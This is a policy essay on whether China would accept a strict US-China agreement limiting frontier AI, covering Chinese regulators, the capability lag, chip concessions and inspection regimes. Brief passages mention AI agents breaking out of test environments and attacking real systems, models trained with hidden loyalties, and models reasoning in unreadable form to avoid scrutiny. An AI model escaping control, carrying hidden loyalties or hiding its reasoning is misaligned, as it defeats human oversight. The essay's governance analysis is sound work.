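The Ministry of State Security could be the hardest to persuade. In September its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to NDTV, and he called for stronger AI security. The ministry therefore has some reason to want American models restrained, but it would have to weigh that against the risk of letting foreigners examine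 Chinese ones.

A civilian regulator could make Alibaba declare its data centres, but it could not enter the army's. If an agreement covered all large groups of AI chips, Xi, as head of the Central Military Commission, would have to order the army to comply. If the agreement left out military computers, Washington would worry that forbidden training had moved to them.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, set up in 2025, brings together leading universities and research institutes. It serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes and is the natural partner for an exchange of testing methods. Its leaders include Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who have all spoken publicly about the dangers of very capable AI. They have some standing with the authorities. A Fudan University transcript shows that Xue appeared as an expert when state television explained Xi's speech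 to viewers. But Washington would be mistaken to treat the association's agreement as the government's.

### Whether the regulators could enforce a treaty

Chinese regulation currently focuses on AI as it reaches users. The main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require many public services to pass a security assessment and register. They exempt companies and institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China. A strict agreement would most need to cover that exempt work, because a company could train a forbidden model and use it only for its own research. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, said in August that China was speeding up its study of a broader AI law, according to NDTV. The drafters of such a law could choose to cover models that are never offered to the public.

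Unlike Anthropic, Beijing has also not proposed independent monitors inside companies. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system of duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. These tools could support a ceiling on compute, but they would do less to show what a company's researchers were trying from week to week.

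Critics doubt that any Chinese regulator could be relied on for long, because each answers to the leadership whose promises it would enforce. Chinese enforcement often comes in campaigns. Leaders announce a priority, officials at every level compete to show results, and the pressure fades when the leaders turn to something else. Regulators were severe with technology companies in 2020 and 2021, then grew much friendlier as the economy weakened. Enforcement of an AI ceiling could follow the same pattern. After a serious accident, officials might enforce it more harshly than the treaty required, but a few years later, with growth slowing and a provincial government eager to protect its local AI company, they might stop checking. An employee who noticed this would have no independent Chinese court or newspaper to take the evidence to.

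Defenders reply that a central order can bind Chinese companies faster than a law can bind American ones. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the initial public offering of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest in history. The state also owns the main electricity grids and many of the data centres, so it could cut off a company that refused to stop training. Washington can act quickly too, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026, but American companies can challenge an order in court and lobby Congress to undo it.

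China's ban on bitcoin mining supports both sides. Miners run specialised computers day and night, so like AI companies they need data centres and a lot of power. Beijing ordered a crackdown in May 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from more than 40% that month to zero in July, then rose back above 20% by September. The Cambridge researchers suspected that many miners had never left and had hidden their location until they felt safer. But the large, visible sites did close, and a frontier training run needs a site more like those than a warehouse with a few machines.

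Whether Chinese authorities would stop a breach of the ceiling depends on who approved it. If an ambitious company or a local government broke the ceiling against Xi's wishes, the central authorities would have strong means of stopping it if they found out. If Xi had approved the breach, no Chinese regulator would report it, and even an independent regulator might not have been told. Washington would then have to rely on its own intelligence and whatever inspections the agreement allowed. Independent oversight has limits in the United States too, since Congress as a whole did not know what the Manhattan Project was for.

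Enforcement can also last in China when leaders give officials a numerical target and a way to measure it. Beijing planned to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 10% between 2000 and 2005, but they rose by more than a quarter. For the next five years it tied provincial officials' careers to the same target and required power plants to install continuous monitors, because some plants had been switching off their filters to save money. Emissions fell by about 14%. A limit on compute could work in much the same way, with meters in data centres and a named official responsible for each centre, but a ban on dangerous research would be far harder to express as a numerical target.

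## How much danger and how large a lag China's leaders see

Chinese regulators would have a ceiling to enforce only if China's leaders wanted one. The argument that a strict agreement serves China's interest relies mostly on the leaders' fear of an American lead they could not close. Fear of losing control of AI would strengthen the argument, but they could have either fear without the other. A leader may think AI is easy to control and still fear an American superintelligence, or think AI is dangerous and not mind being seven months behind.

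### Signs that officials fear losing control

Ding Xuexiang gave the best-known warning from a Chinese leader at Davos in January 2025. If reckless competition continued, he said, "then we will see a 'gray rhino'", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore (quoted in MIRI's collection). *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), from Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, led with the speech because Ding is one of China's top seven officials. But he was talking about competition between countries, and it is unclear from the quote whether he meant a machine out of control, a war or something else.

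A party decision from July 2024 probably matters more, because its audience was Chinese officials rather than foreign executives. The Economist, which MIRI also quotes, reported that the Central Committee listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters and, for the first time, called for monitoring AI safety.

Official technical guidance has also become more specific. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has issued an AI safety framework every year since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second edition discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. The third, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models learn to improve themselves, and that people should be vigilant about whether it will outrun human foresight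 and control. This is close to what Kokotajlo calls an intelligence explosion. The framework came out only days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, but it is about 130 pages long, so it is very unlikely to have been written in response.

Regulators have begun to require companies to act on the concern. In May 2026, the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to notice, interrupt and reverse agents' improper behaviour, and users should make the final decisions. The government is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, urged particular vigilance on 1 September about frontier models that break out of test environments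 and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done much the same to Hugging Face in July.

In these rules, though, "loss of control" mostly means that an agent does something its user did not intend. A Chinese report on agent standards, summarised in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems, and also proposes limits on how independently an agent may act. Officials could write all of these rules without believing that superintelligence is possible. But a regulator who already requires companies to be able to stop an agent would more easily see why companies should be able to stop a training run.

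### What Chinese researchers write and read

Chinese scientists are publishing more about the danger. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Monthly output rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the group's latest annual count, cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). These figures are encouraging, but they reflect what researchers find interesting and can get funded. Chinese researchers are also publishing much more about AI in general, so the share of papers about safety would be more informative than the number.

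Some of these scientists do reach the leadership. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned at the Shanghai conference in 2025 that self-improving models could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event. Outsiders don't know whether he told the Politburo this.

Western writing on the subject also has a large Chinese audience. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analyses 61 mainland sources on four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. Two of the essays, Kokotajlo's earlier scenario "AI 2027" and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", probably each reached more than a million readers in China. About 85% of the sources reported the arguments without taking a position, though many of those were clearly sympathetic.

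But Chinese editors often left out the rivalry between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Only 43% of the sources mentioned it. One popular account published a timeline of "AI 2027" with everything about China removed. The study attributes such cuts mainly to self-censorship, and partly to readers' greater interest in the technology. Chinese readers therefore often read that AI could escape human control, but not that a lead of a few months could settle the contest between the two countries. Plan A depends on China's leaders believing the second idea even more than the first.

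Leaders and their advisers can read the original essays. "Superintelligence Strategy", which argues that rival states may deter each other from building superintelligence, had the fewest Chinese articles about it, only six, but it was the one that a state-backed think tank discussed. The government may be more interested in the rivalry than the public coverage suggests, though a single think tank is weak evidence.

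### Growth as the first priority

Beijing's concern about the danger has grown alongside its enthusiasm for AI. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, China increasingly treated AI as a key engine of economic growth and encouraged its use throughout the economy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which also noted more concrete Chinese talk about catastrophic risks. In the 2026 framework, TC260 warns that AI might outrun human control, and a page later calls promoting innovation and development in AI the "first priority".

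Most Chinese officials seem to think they can manage the risk. CNA reported that policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a safety report that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon.

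That ranking depends on a forecast, and forecasts about AI have changed quickly. An official who accepted the think tank's reasoning but came to expect superintelligence within three years would have to rank the problem near the top. Americans who want to persuade Chinese officials might therefore do better to present evidence about timing than to describe the catastrophe again.

Day-to-day practice shows even less fear of superintelligence. After the 2026 Shanghai conference, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that the authorities still concentrated on information security and on whether AI-generated content followed state rules. Chinese frontier companies generally treated safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a research priority. According to Concordia AI figures quoted by Thorbecke, only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results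 with any release in the past year.

American warnings also meet with suspicion in China. In September, China Daily called the appeals for a slowdown from Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reported. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. The Americans who warn most forcefully may therefore be the least persuasive, especially when they also want tighter chip controls. Chinese scientists such as Zheng would probably be more persuasive.

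### What an official speech can prove

Analysts can too easily read fear of AI into official texts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) infers some concern about loss of control from an official's use of the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable". But Chinese officials apply that slogan to many technologies, and "controllable" can also mean that China does not depend on foreign suppliers, as it might in a speech about chips.

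Even a clear warning from China's leaders is weak evidence that they seriously fear losing control of AI, because leaders who wanted only to look responsible would give a similar speech. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that they have this fear, and that leaders with it would give such a speech 90% of the time and leaders without it 70% of the time. The speech should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 36%. A rule that cost Chinese companies money would be stronger evidence. If fearful leaders would impose it 60% of the time and others 20%, the estimate would rise from 30% to 56%.

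The percentages are invented, but they show why the rules on agents are better evidence than the Davos speech. An order from Beijing to halt a training run for fear of losing control would be better evidence still, but no public source shows one.

Speeches do show what officials can safely discuss. Xi himself spoke in July 2026 of forestalling loss of control, so Chinese negotiators take no political risk by raising the subject, and American negotiators can quote him. But his words don't show how much growth he would give up to reduce the danger, and a strict agreement would require him to give up some.

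### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has the longest data series on the lag. It combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares when American and Chinese models reached similar scores. Since 2023 every model at the frontier has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

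The scores behind that average run only to December 2025. At that point, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154, and the best Chinese models, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had scored about 145. The Chinese models were still slightly below OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025 and scored 147, though the margins of error overlap.

Later measurements suggest a shorter lag. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute focuses on security risks such as hacking, so its estimate may not hold for other abilities. Epoch AI compared open-weight models from all countries with the best closed models and found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest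 open-weight models are Chinese, so this figure is a rough guide to China's position.

Still, a lag measured in months can shrink without the capability gap narrowing, because when the leading models improve faster, they gain the same number of points in less time. The four months in Epoch's comparison correspond to 8 points on its index, almost the same as the 9 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the best Chinese models in December.

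Companies' own test results can make the lag look even smaller. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the scores it published were close to those of American models launched between one and seven weeks earlier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 doubts that K3 had caught up. Companies choose which results to publish, and a model can do well on familiar tests but worse on unfamiliar work. All these comparisons also cover only released models, and neither side knows exactly what the other has in its laboratories.

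The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Minimax and Zhipu are much smaller than Alibaba, so the comparison exaggerates China's overall disadvantage. Still, a company with less compute can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

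Chinese chips are improving on paper, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that their software is unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

These figures are a problem for Plan A, which assumes that America's extra compute will widen its lead. America has had far more compute throughout this period, yet the lag has not grown and may have shrunk. Chinese companies can learn from published research, hire good engineers and train on the outputs of American models. Kokotajlo's best reply is that compute will matter much more once AI systems do most of the research, because the country with more chips can run more of them. That may well be right, but China's leaders would have to trust a prediction over their own experience of the past three years.

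### Whether a few months could be fatal

A seven-month lag matters little if AI progress is slow. Chinese companies would sell slightly worse products, and China's army would get some tools a little late. The lag becomes frightening if progress speeds up sharply while China stays seven months behind.

On Epoch's index, the best American model was about 9 points ahead of the best Chinese ones in December 2025. If American progress became three times as fast and the lag in months stayed the same, the gap would grow to about 26 points, slightly more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were released two and a half years apart. China could therefore fall a whole technological generation behind within seven months. At ten times the speed, which some people expect when AI does the research, the gap would be far beyond anything the index has measured.

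The lag might also shrink as progress speeds up, since Chinese companies would have more to copy and their own AI systems to help them. But American companies might stop releasing their best models, which would leave less to copy. Nobody has data from an intelligence explosion, so a Chinese leader has to rely on judgement.

There is little public sign that China's leaders consider the lag fatal. Li Yan of CICIR thinks the two countries are at the same stage, and state media have claimed that Washington sought talks because it feared China was gaining. The reaction to Amodei also suggests that Beijing does not expect an American superintelligence to threaten its rule. If it did, it should have welcomed an offer by leading American companies to slow down, even with objectionable terms on chips attached. Instead, state newspapers ridiculed the offer, and officials kept asking for access to technology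 rather than limits on American laboratories.

However, leaders who thought they were losing would have good reason to hide it. Admitting it would encourage Washington to demand more and would undermine the domestic story about China's rise. So Chinese leaders' silence about the lag is even weaker evidence of what they privately believe than their speeches about the danger are. Large secret spending on AI or attempts to steal model weights would be better evidence, though still ambiguous, because a confident country might do the same.

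### Chips as a price

If Beijing does not think it needs rescuing, Washington would have to offer something else, and chips are the obvious candidate. Chinese developers want American chips, and the US government decides whether companies may sell them. The Asia Society found that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. As a sign of goodwill, its Chinese contacts most wanted Washington to take companies off those lists, a step they described as a small concession for America and highly symbolic for China.

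Washington has at times allowed and at times blocked Chinese access to AI chips, without asking for any limit on AI in return. The terms of the H200 licences made Beijing suspicious. The licences are also a weaker concession than they look, because Chinese companies may buy fewer chips than allowed if their government discourages them.

Chinese companies had also been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, through data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to restrict this. The new rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The next day, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead,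 according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day of the summit.

Xi's response at the summit was mild. He urged both sides to avoid escalation and manage the differences they could not yet resolve, and the Chinese readout did not mention chips. One analyst quoted by Head Topics thought Beijing had prepared for the worst but preferred to keep a low profile and wait for Washington's next move. Another analyst said Beijing also sees Trump as a restraint on harder-line Americans, which gives it a reason not to embarrass him. This patience suggests that the controls hurt China but have not yet made its leaders desperate.

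The new rule gives Washington one more thing to offer, but Beijing has reason to doubt the offer because a department that can impose a rule in three days can withdraw a concession just as quickly. American negotiators would worry that they could not take chips back once China had installed them. Delivering the chips in stages, each after an inspection, would reduce both worries.

Trump also weakened the offer by telling Fox News that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Beijing has little reason to make concessions for old chips that it may get anyway. If Chinese companies solve their software problems in the meantime, access to American chips will be less valuable to them every year. Congress may strengthen the American position with a bill that would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, which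 China cannot easily replace.

Chips would appeal most to leaders who see AI mainly as a source of growth. They want to use AI in factories, schools and hospitals, which takes many chips even if the models do not improve. A deal that capped the capability of new models but supplied plenty of chips to run them could give these leaders much of what they want. Leaders who feared an American superintelligence would care most about the cap and would probably sign without the chips.

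### Four versions of Beijing

What Beijing would seek in a negotiation therefore depends on how its leaders see both the danger and the lag.

| | A lag of months looks fatal | A lag of months looks tolerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leaders fear losing control of AI** | Beijing wants a strict agreement soon and might accept foreign inspectors to get one. | Beijing wants both countries to take precautions. It insists on equal rules, and can wait for them unless it thinks the danger is close. |
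| **Leaders think AI is governable** | Beijing wants to slow the United States down. It may accept limits on itself as the price, but would be tempted to cheat. | Beijing wants chips, markets and a say in global rules. It accepts an incident channel and refuses a ceiling on development. |

The public evidence puts today's leaders in the bottom right, perhaps moving upwards. They take loss of control more seriously than they did in 2024, but most of their rules concern misbehaving agents and they still put development first. What they have signed so far fits this position. Their choice may change, because a Chinese model escaping and shutting down part of a Chinese city would convince them more than anything Americans write about the danger.

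An American breakthrough could move them to the left instead. When the minister of state security warned that models such as Mythos could endanger China's infrastructure, he was worried about a rival using a powerful tool, not about AI that nobody could control. If China's leaders saw such a tool break into Chinese networks at will, they might quickly decide that a lag of a few months mattered.

Plan A's case for China's consent is weakest in the right-hand column, as one of its authors has conceded. In the bottom right, this weakness nearly defeats the case, because Beijing has no strong motive to accept a ceiling. In the top right, Beijing still has some motive, since an American model that escaped human control would endanger China however close the race had been. The arguments in Plan A about safety could still persuade Beijing there, but not those about losing the race.

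The strength of the fear would also affect the terms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments that strongly believe in a danger will accept more intrusion to reduce it. His example is nuclear inspection, which many countries accepted because they thought nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. He assumes that any governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would fear it about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. This may be true of governments already negotiating, but Beijing's willingness to negotiate is in doubt.

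Finke also expects governments that see large benefits in AI to care more about lifting the limits once development is safe. Chinese leaders focused on growth would surely ask when the limits would be eased, and who would decide, before they asked about inspectors.

### A deal that mostly binds the United States

The bottom-left version of Beijing could want an agreement very different from Plan A. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one in a short hypothetical story. An American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and nobody steals the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to start an intelligence explosion, and threatens war if they continue.

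Scher and Thiergart set their story in early 2026 and call it plausible, not a forecast. No such crisis has happened. In the story, the two governments avoid a war that could become nuclear by making a mostly one-way agreement, in which China checks that American AI development is moving slowly. Inspectors pay little attention to China because it has too little compute to do much. In return for waiting, China might also get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

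This arrangement would spare Beijing the most painful part of a strict deal, because it would not have to admit many foreign inspectors or halt a large programme of its own. To accept it, Chinese officials would only need to believe that an American superintelligence could destroy their government, even if they did not share Kokotajlo's fear of uncontrolled AI.

The terms would be very bad for Washington. A president would have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres under threat of war, while American inspectors saw little in return, and then defend this to Congress. Most presidents would rather refuse and assume China was bluffing, since China would also be risking its own destruction. The threat would be credible only if China's leaders thought that doing nothing was about as dangerous as fighting, and after years of dismissing American warnings, they might find it hard to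 convince Washington that they believed this.

The agreement would also become outdated as China bought or built more chips. If China had 20% as much compute as the United States, Washington might accept only light inspection of China. If it had half as much, a secret Chinese programme could overtake the slowed American one, and Washington would demand the same access it had given China. If China's compute were growing quickly, the two governments would do better to include two-way inspections in the agreement from the start, even if most of the inspectors were Chinese in the first years.

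## How much research each side would have to show: total and filtered transparency

Even a mostly one-way agreement needs inspectors, who may learn a rival's methods while checking that it keeps its promises. Each government would therefore have to decide how much of its research it could safely show.

### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their weapons. Both sides could save money by agreeing not to run an arms race. Fear of cheating is the obvious reason they rarely do, but a country could remove its rival's fear by letting it look wherever it liked, so Coe and Vaynman ask why countries refuse.

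They answer that an agreement has to meet two requirements at once. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting what they learned, in a war or an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected country can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman set this out in a formal model, and a simplified version of the condition for deterring cheats shows how it works. Suppose a country can try to arm in secret, and each attempt succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, inspectors notice it with probability *τ*, which rises as the country opens up. The country loses the rewards of the agreement if the attempt succeeds, because everyone can then see the new weapons, or if inspectors notice a failed attempt. Leaving aside the cost of trying, cheating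 does not pay when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *R* ≥ *λ* × *G*,

where *R* is the value of the rewards and *G* is the gain from the new weapons. Let *G* be ten times *R*. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, inspectors need to notice at least 47% of failed attempts. If it has an 8% chance, they need to notice 78%. So if secret AI projects became only slightly more likely to succeed, inspections might have to become much more intrusive.

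How much a state can safely show inspectors depends on what other secrets they would see. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers still limited large warships, which they could count by spying. The American and Soviet governments accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles only after they came to think the inspections would expose less.

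Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their case studies account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They show only that this problem came up in each case, not how much of the spending it caused, and they chose the cases themselves. Still, the cases differ enough in period and weapons to suggest that the problem is common.

AI looks like a hard case. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of governments that want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses, and frontier AI has many civilian uses. The evidence of compliance is also often the information a side wants to keep secret. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but an inspector who reads the code to check whether a training run is legal also learns how to do the training.

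Limiting what inspectors can see could ease the problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Open Skies Treaty did this for surveillance flights. Countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own aircraft. AI inspections would need a similar agreement on how much detail each side may see.

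### Four ways to run frontier research

The AI Futures Project has described four regimes for frontier research under a slowdown, which differ in who sees the research. All four are meant to let each government check the other without trusting it, keep model weights safe from foreign spies, and let the public use frontier models.

| Regime | Who sees the research | Can companies train new frontier models? |
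| --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone, at once | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, while the public gets redacted reports | Yes |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site | Yes |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody needs to, because inspectors check compute | No |

The AI Futures Project's scenario includes an imagined discovery that shows how the regimes would work in practice. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job from fairly little data. The method could be very profitable, but it is also dangerous, because safety tests examine a model before release and a model that uses this method would keep changing afterwards.

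Under a ban, the company could not legally run large experiments on continual learning. Inspectors would check declared computers and visit buildings, and neither country would need to see the other's code. Plan A uses a version of this regime during its first halt. Of the four regimes, a ban exposes the fewest algorithms to a rival, but it also stops companies from developing new models.

### What crosses the boundary under total transparency

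Plan A prefers total research transparency, which would divide data centres into two kinds. Inference centres would run approved models for customers, and only the models' answers would leave the centre. Research centres would train new models and run experiments. Companies would still own these centres, but American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure that each company logged what it did.

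The logs would go into two databases inside the research centre. A closed one would hold the model weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details, and no human could read it directly. An open one would hold nearly everything else, including code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems. People outside could request anything in the open database, or ask an AI system to read it and write a report. Anything released this way would also go into a free public record.

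All of this would travel over a link limited to about one megabyte per second to protect the model weights. People would bid for space on it. A few megabytes of training code would get through in seconds, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take more than 11 days even if a thief had the whole link. The thief would also have to disguise the weights, because the public record would contain a copy of whatever was sent. Someone patient might still manage it, so other defences would be needed too.

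The weights would be allowed to leave through a separate fast connection to the inference centres. Guards would carry logs of the riskiest uses back to the research centres for safety researchers to study. Staff could go home and talk about their work, which would be public anyway. Outsiders could buy computing time inside a research centre and run their own experiments on unfinished models.

In the scenario, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice the Chinese work on continual learning. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators and outside assessors want to ban it, and the two presidents argue until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The public debate makes it more likely that someone notices the danger, but anyone running a covert project has a chance to read the results before the ban takes effect. Plan A mainly addresses this by discouraging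 companies from developing powerful new algorithms, so that models improve mostly through larger training runs.

The forum reviewer who questioned China's interest in the deal also objected that governments could read most of what people asked AI systems. Plan A would guarantee unrecorded use only for less capable models running on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, a tiny share of the world's projected computing power. One of the plan's authors at the AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share were private. Filtered transparency uses the same kind of inference centres, so redacting research reports would not protect customers' privacy.

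### What the filter lets out

Under filtered transparency, researchers work in the same secured site as their computers. Auditors from both countries work there too, with enough access to verify the agreement and judge whether the research is safe. Information may enter freely, but the only things that may leave are people, reports that both sides have approved, and model weights sent to inference centres.

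If the Chinese company discovered its method at such a site, American auditors would see it. They would write a report, and the two governments would negotiate over what to black out. A lightly redacted version might include a description of the method and the test results. Scientists anywhere could then check the company's safety claims, and competitors could copy most of the method. A more heavily redacted version might reveal only that a new kind of continual learning had made models better at office work and that auditors doubted the safety tests. The public could then demand a ban, but outside scientists could not tell whether the auditors' doubts were justified. The most heavily redacted version might reveal only that auditors had examined one new method and found it within the rules.

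How filtered transparency works in practice therefore depends on how much is redacted. It is close to total transparency if very little is, and for the public it is close to algorithmic security if a great deal is, though people who go home can still take ideas with them. If the treaty required redacted reports but didn't limit the redactions, officials could move from one extreme to the other without amending it.

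Algorithmic security would stop people from leaving the data centre, to keep them from taking algorithms out. Auditors could not write detailed reports either, because someone might hide encoded pieces of a model in ordinary-looking text. Each government would have to rely on auditors it could hardly question. It is hard to imagine an American president accepting a one-word assurance from an auditor who had spent a year locked inside a Chinese data centre, or Xi accepting one from an auditor in California.

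### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project's current best guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It calls these numbers very rough and says its team are not security experts. Some progress would not leak even under total transparency, because it takes the form of large datasets that stay inside the research centres.

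This simple calculation is only an illustration of what these fractions could mean for a covert project. Suppose legal projects improve their algorithms until they need a tenth of the compute to get the same result, a tenfold gain. Algorithmic improvements multiply, so it makes sense to apply the fractions to the logarithm of the gain. If a covert project received a fraction *f* of the progress, its efficiency would improve by a factor of 10 to the power *f*.

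| Regime | Fraction leaked | Covert project's gain | Legal projects' remaining advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total transparency | 67% | 4.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0 times | 3.4 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4 times | 7.2 times |

The filter helps, but a covert project would still become three times as efficient without discovering anything itself. The difference between the regimes grows as legal research continues. After a hundredfold gain from legal research, the covert project would be about 22 times as efficient under total transparency, 8.7 times under filtered transparency and 1.9 times under algorithmic security.

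The calculation leaves out anything the covert project invents and how long outside research takes to reach it. Published code is available at once, but an engineer who remembers a method may pass it on months later and get some of it wrong. A long delay could protect legal projects as much as a smaller leak would. The guesses also do not include an estimate of how heavily officials would redact the reports.

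They do suggest that the filter is weakest against leaks through people who enter and leave the site. Moving from total to filtered transparency reduces the leak by 20 percentage points, and keeping everyone on site reduces it by another 33. The AI Futures Project expects algorithms to escape mainly through these people under filtered transparency. If so, negotiators who spent months arguing over the wording of the reports would be neglecting the main source of leaks.

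The filter also does the least to stop the parties most likely to cheat, the American and Chinese governments. A commenter under the AI Futures Project announcement pointed out that both could probably run covert projects with more compute and knowledge than any outsider. Under filtered transparency, both would have auditors who saw the algorithms every day. Redacted reports could keep a discovery from criminals or a third country, but the United States could not count on them to keep it from China.

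### What the public would lose

Filtered transparency keeps the parts of Plan A that the two governments need most. Each could verify the other's compliance, the public could use the new models, and the governments could still limit training. But they would make worse decisions about those limits. The AI Futures Project recommends total transparency mainly for that reason, since it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

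Under filtered transparency, a small group inside the site would judge whether a model was safe. Company employees would know the most about the model, but they would also gain the most from a favourable decision. Auditors could miss a mistake that an outside academic would have found. If a company accused a regulator of bias, courts and legislators would have little independent evidence.

Filtered transparency would also give companies more reason to race. Many AI researchers value models that reason in readable text, because people can check that text for signs of trouble. A company might get better results from a model that reasons in long strings of numbers that nobody can read. Under total transparency, everyone could copy the method immediately, so the company would gain little by taking the risk. A filter would let it keep the advantage and give it a reason to persuade its auditors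 that the method is less dangerous than it sounds.

Another commenter, however, argued that AI has advanced largely because researchers gave away their discoveries, including Google's 2017 design for the transformer, the basis of today's language models. Publishing everything reduces the reward for making a discovery but gives every other laboratory something to build on. A member of the AI Futures Project who helped write the plan sees the weaker reward as an advantage, and considers some algorithmic progress acceptable and probably necessary for alignment. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, but Plan A does not depend entirely on the answer because it also limits algorithmic research directly.

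Third, filtered transparency weakens protection against hidden loyalties. A company could train a model to favour its owners, or a government could secretly order the company to build in a hidden loyalty. If every step of training is public, outsiders can look for evidence of this. Under filtered transparency, auditors could miss it, or ignore it because their own government approved. Chinese auditors might catch an American company training its model to secretly favour a president, but they might also decide it was not their concern.

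Total transparency could make some safety work worse, because a company that had to publish every embarrassing test result might run fewer of the tests it expected to go badly. Another commenter noted that total transparency is also irreversible. The two governments could start with heavy redaction and relax it later, but they could not take back an algorithm once it was published.

### Ajeya Cotra's case for openness

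Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, and ran its Frontier Risk Report on the danger of losing control of AI. She argues in Planned Obsolescence that assessing AI companies from the outside would have been much easier under total transparency.

METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk, so Cotra's team worked out its argument first and wrote questions to fit it. The team could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form humans couldn't read, and all four participating companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) said theirs didn't. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail, so it had little chance of discovering a problem it hadn't already thought of. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking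 "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

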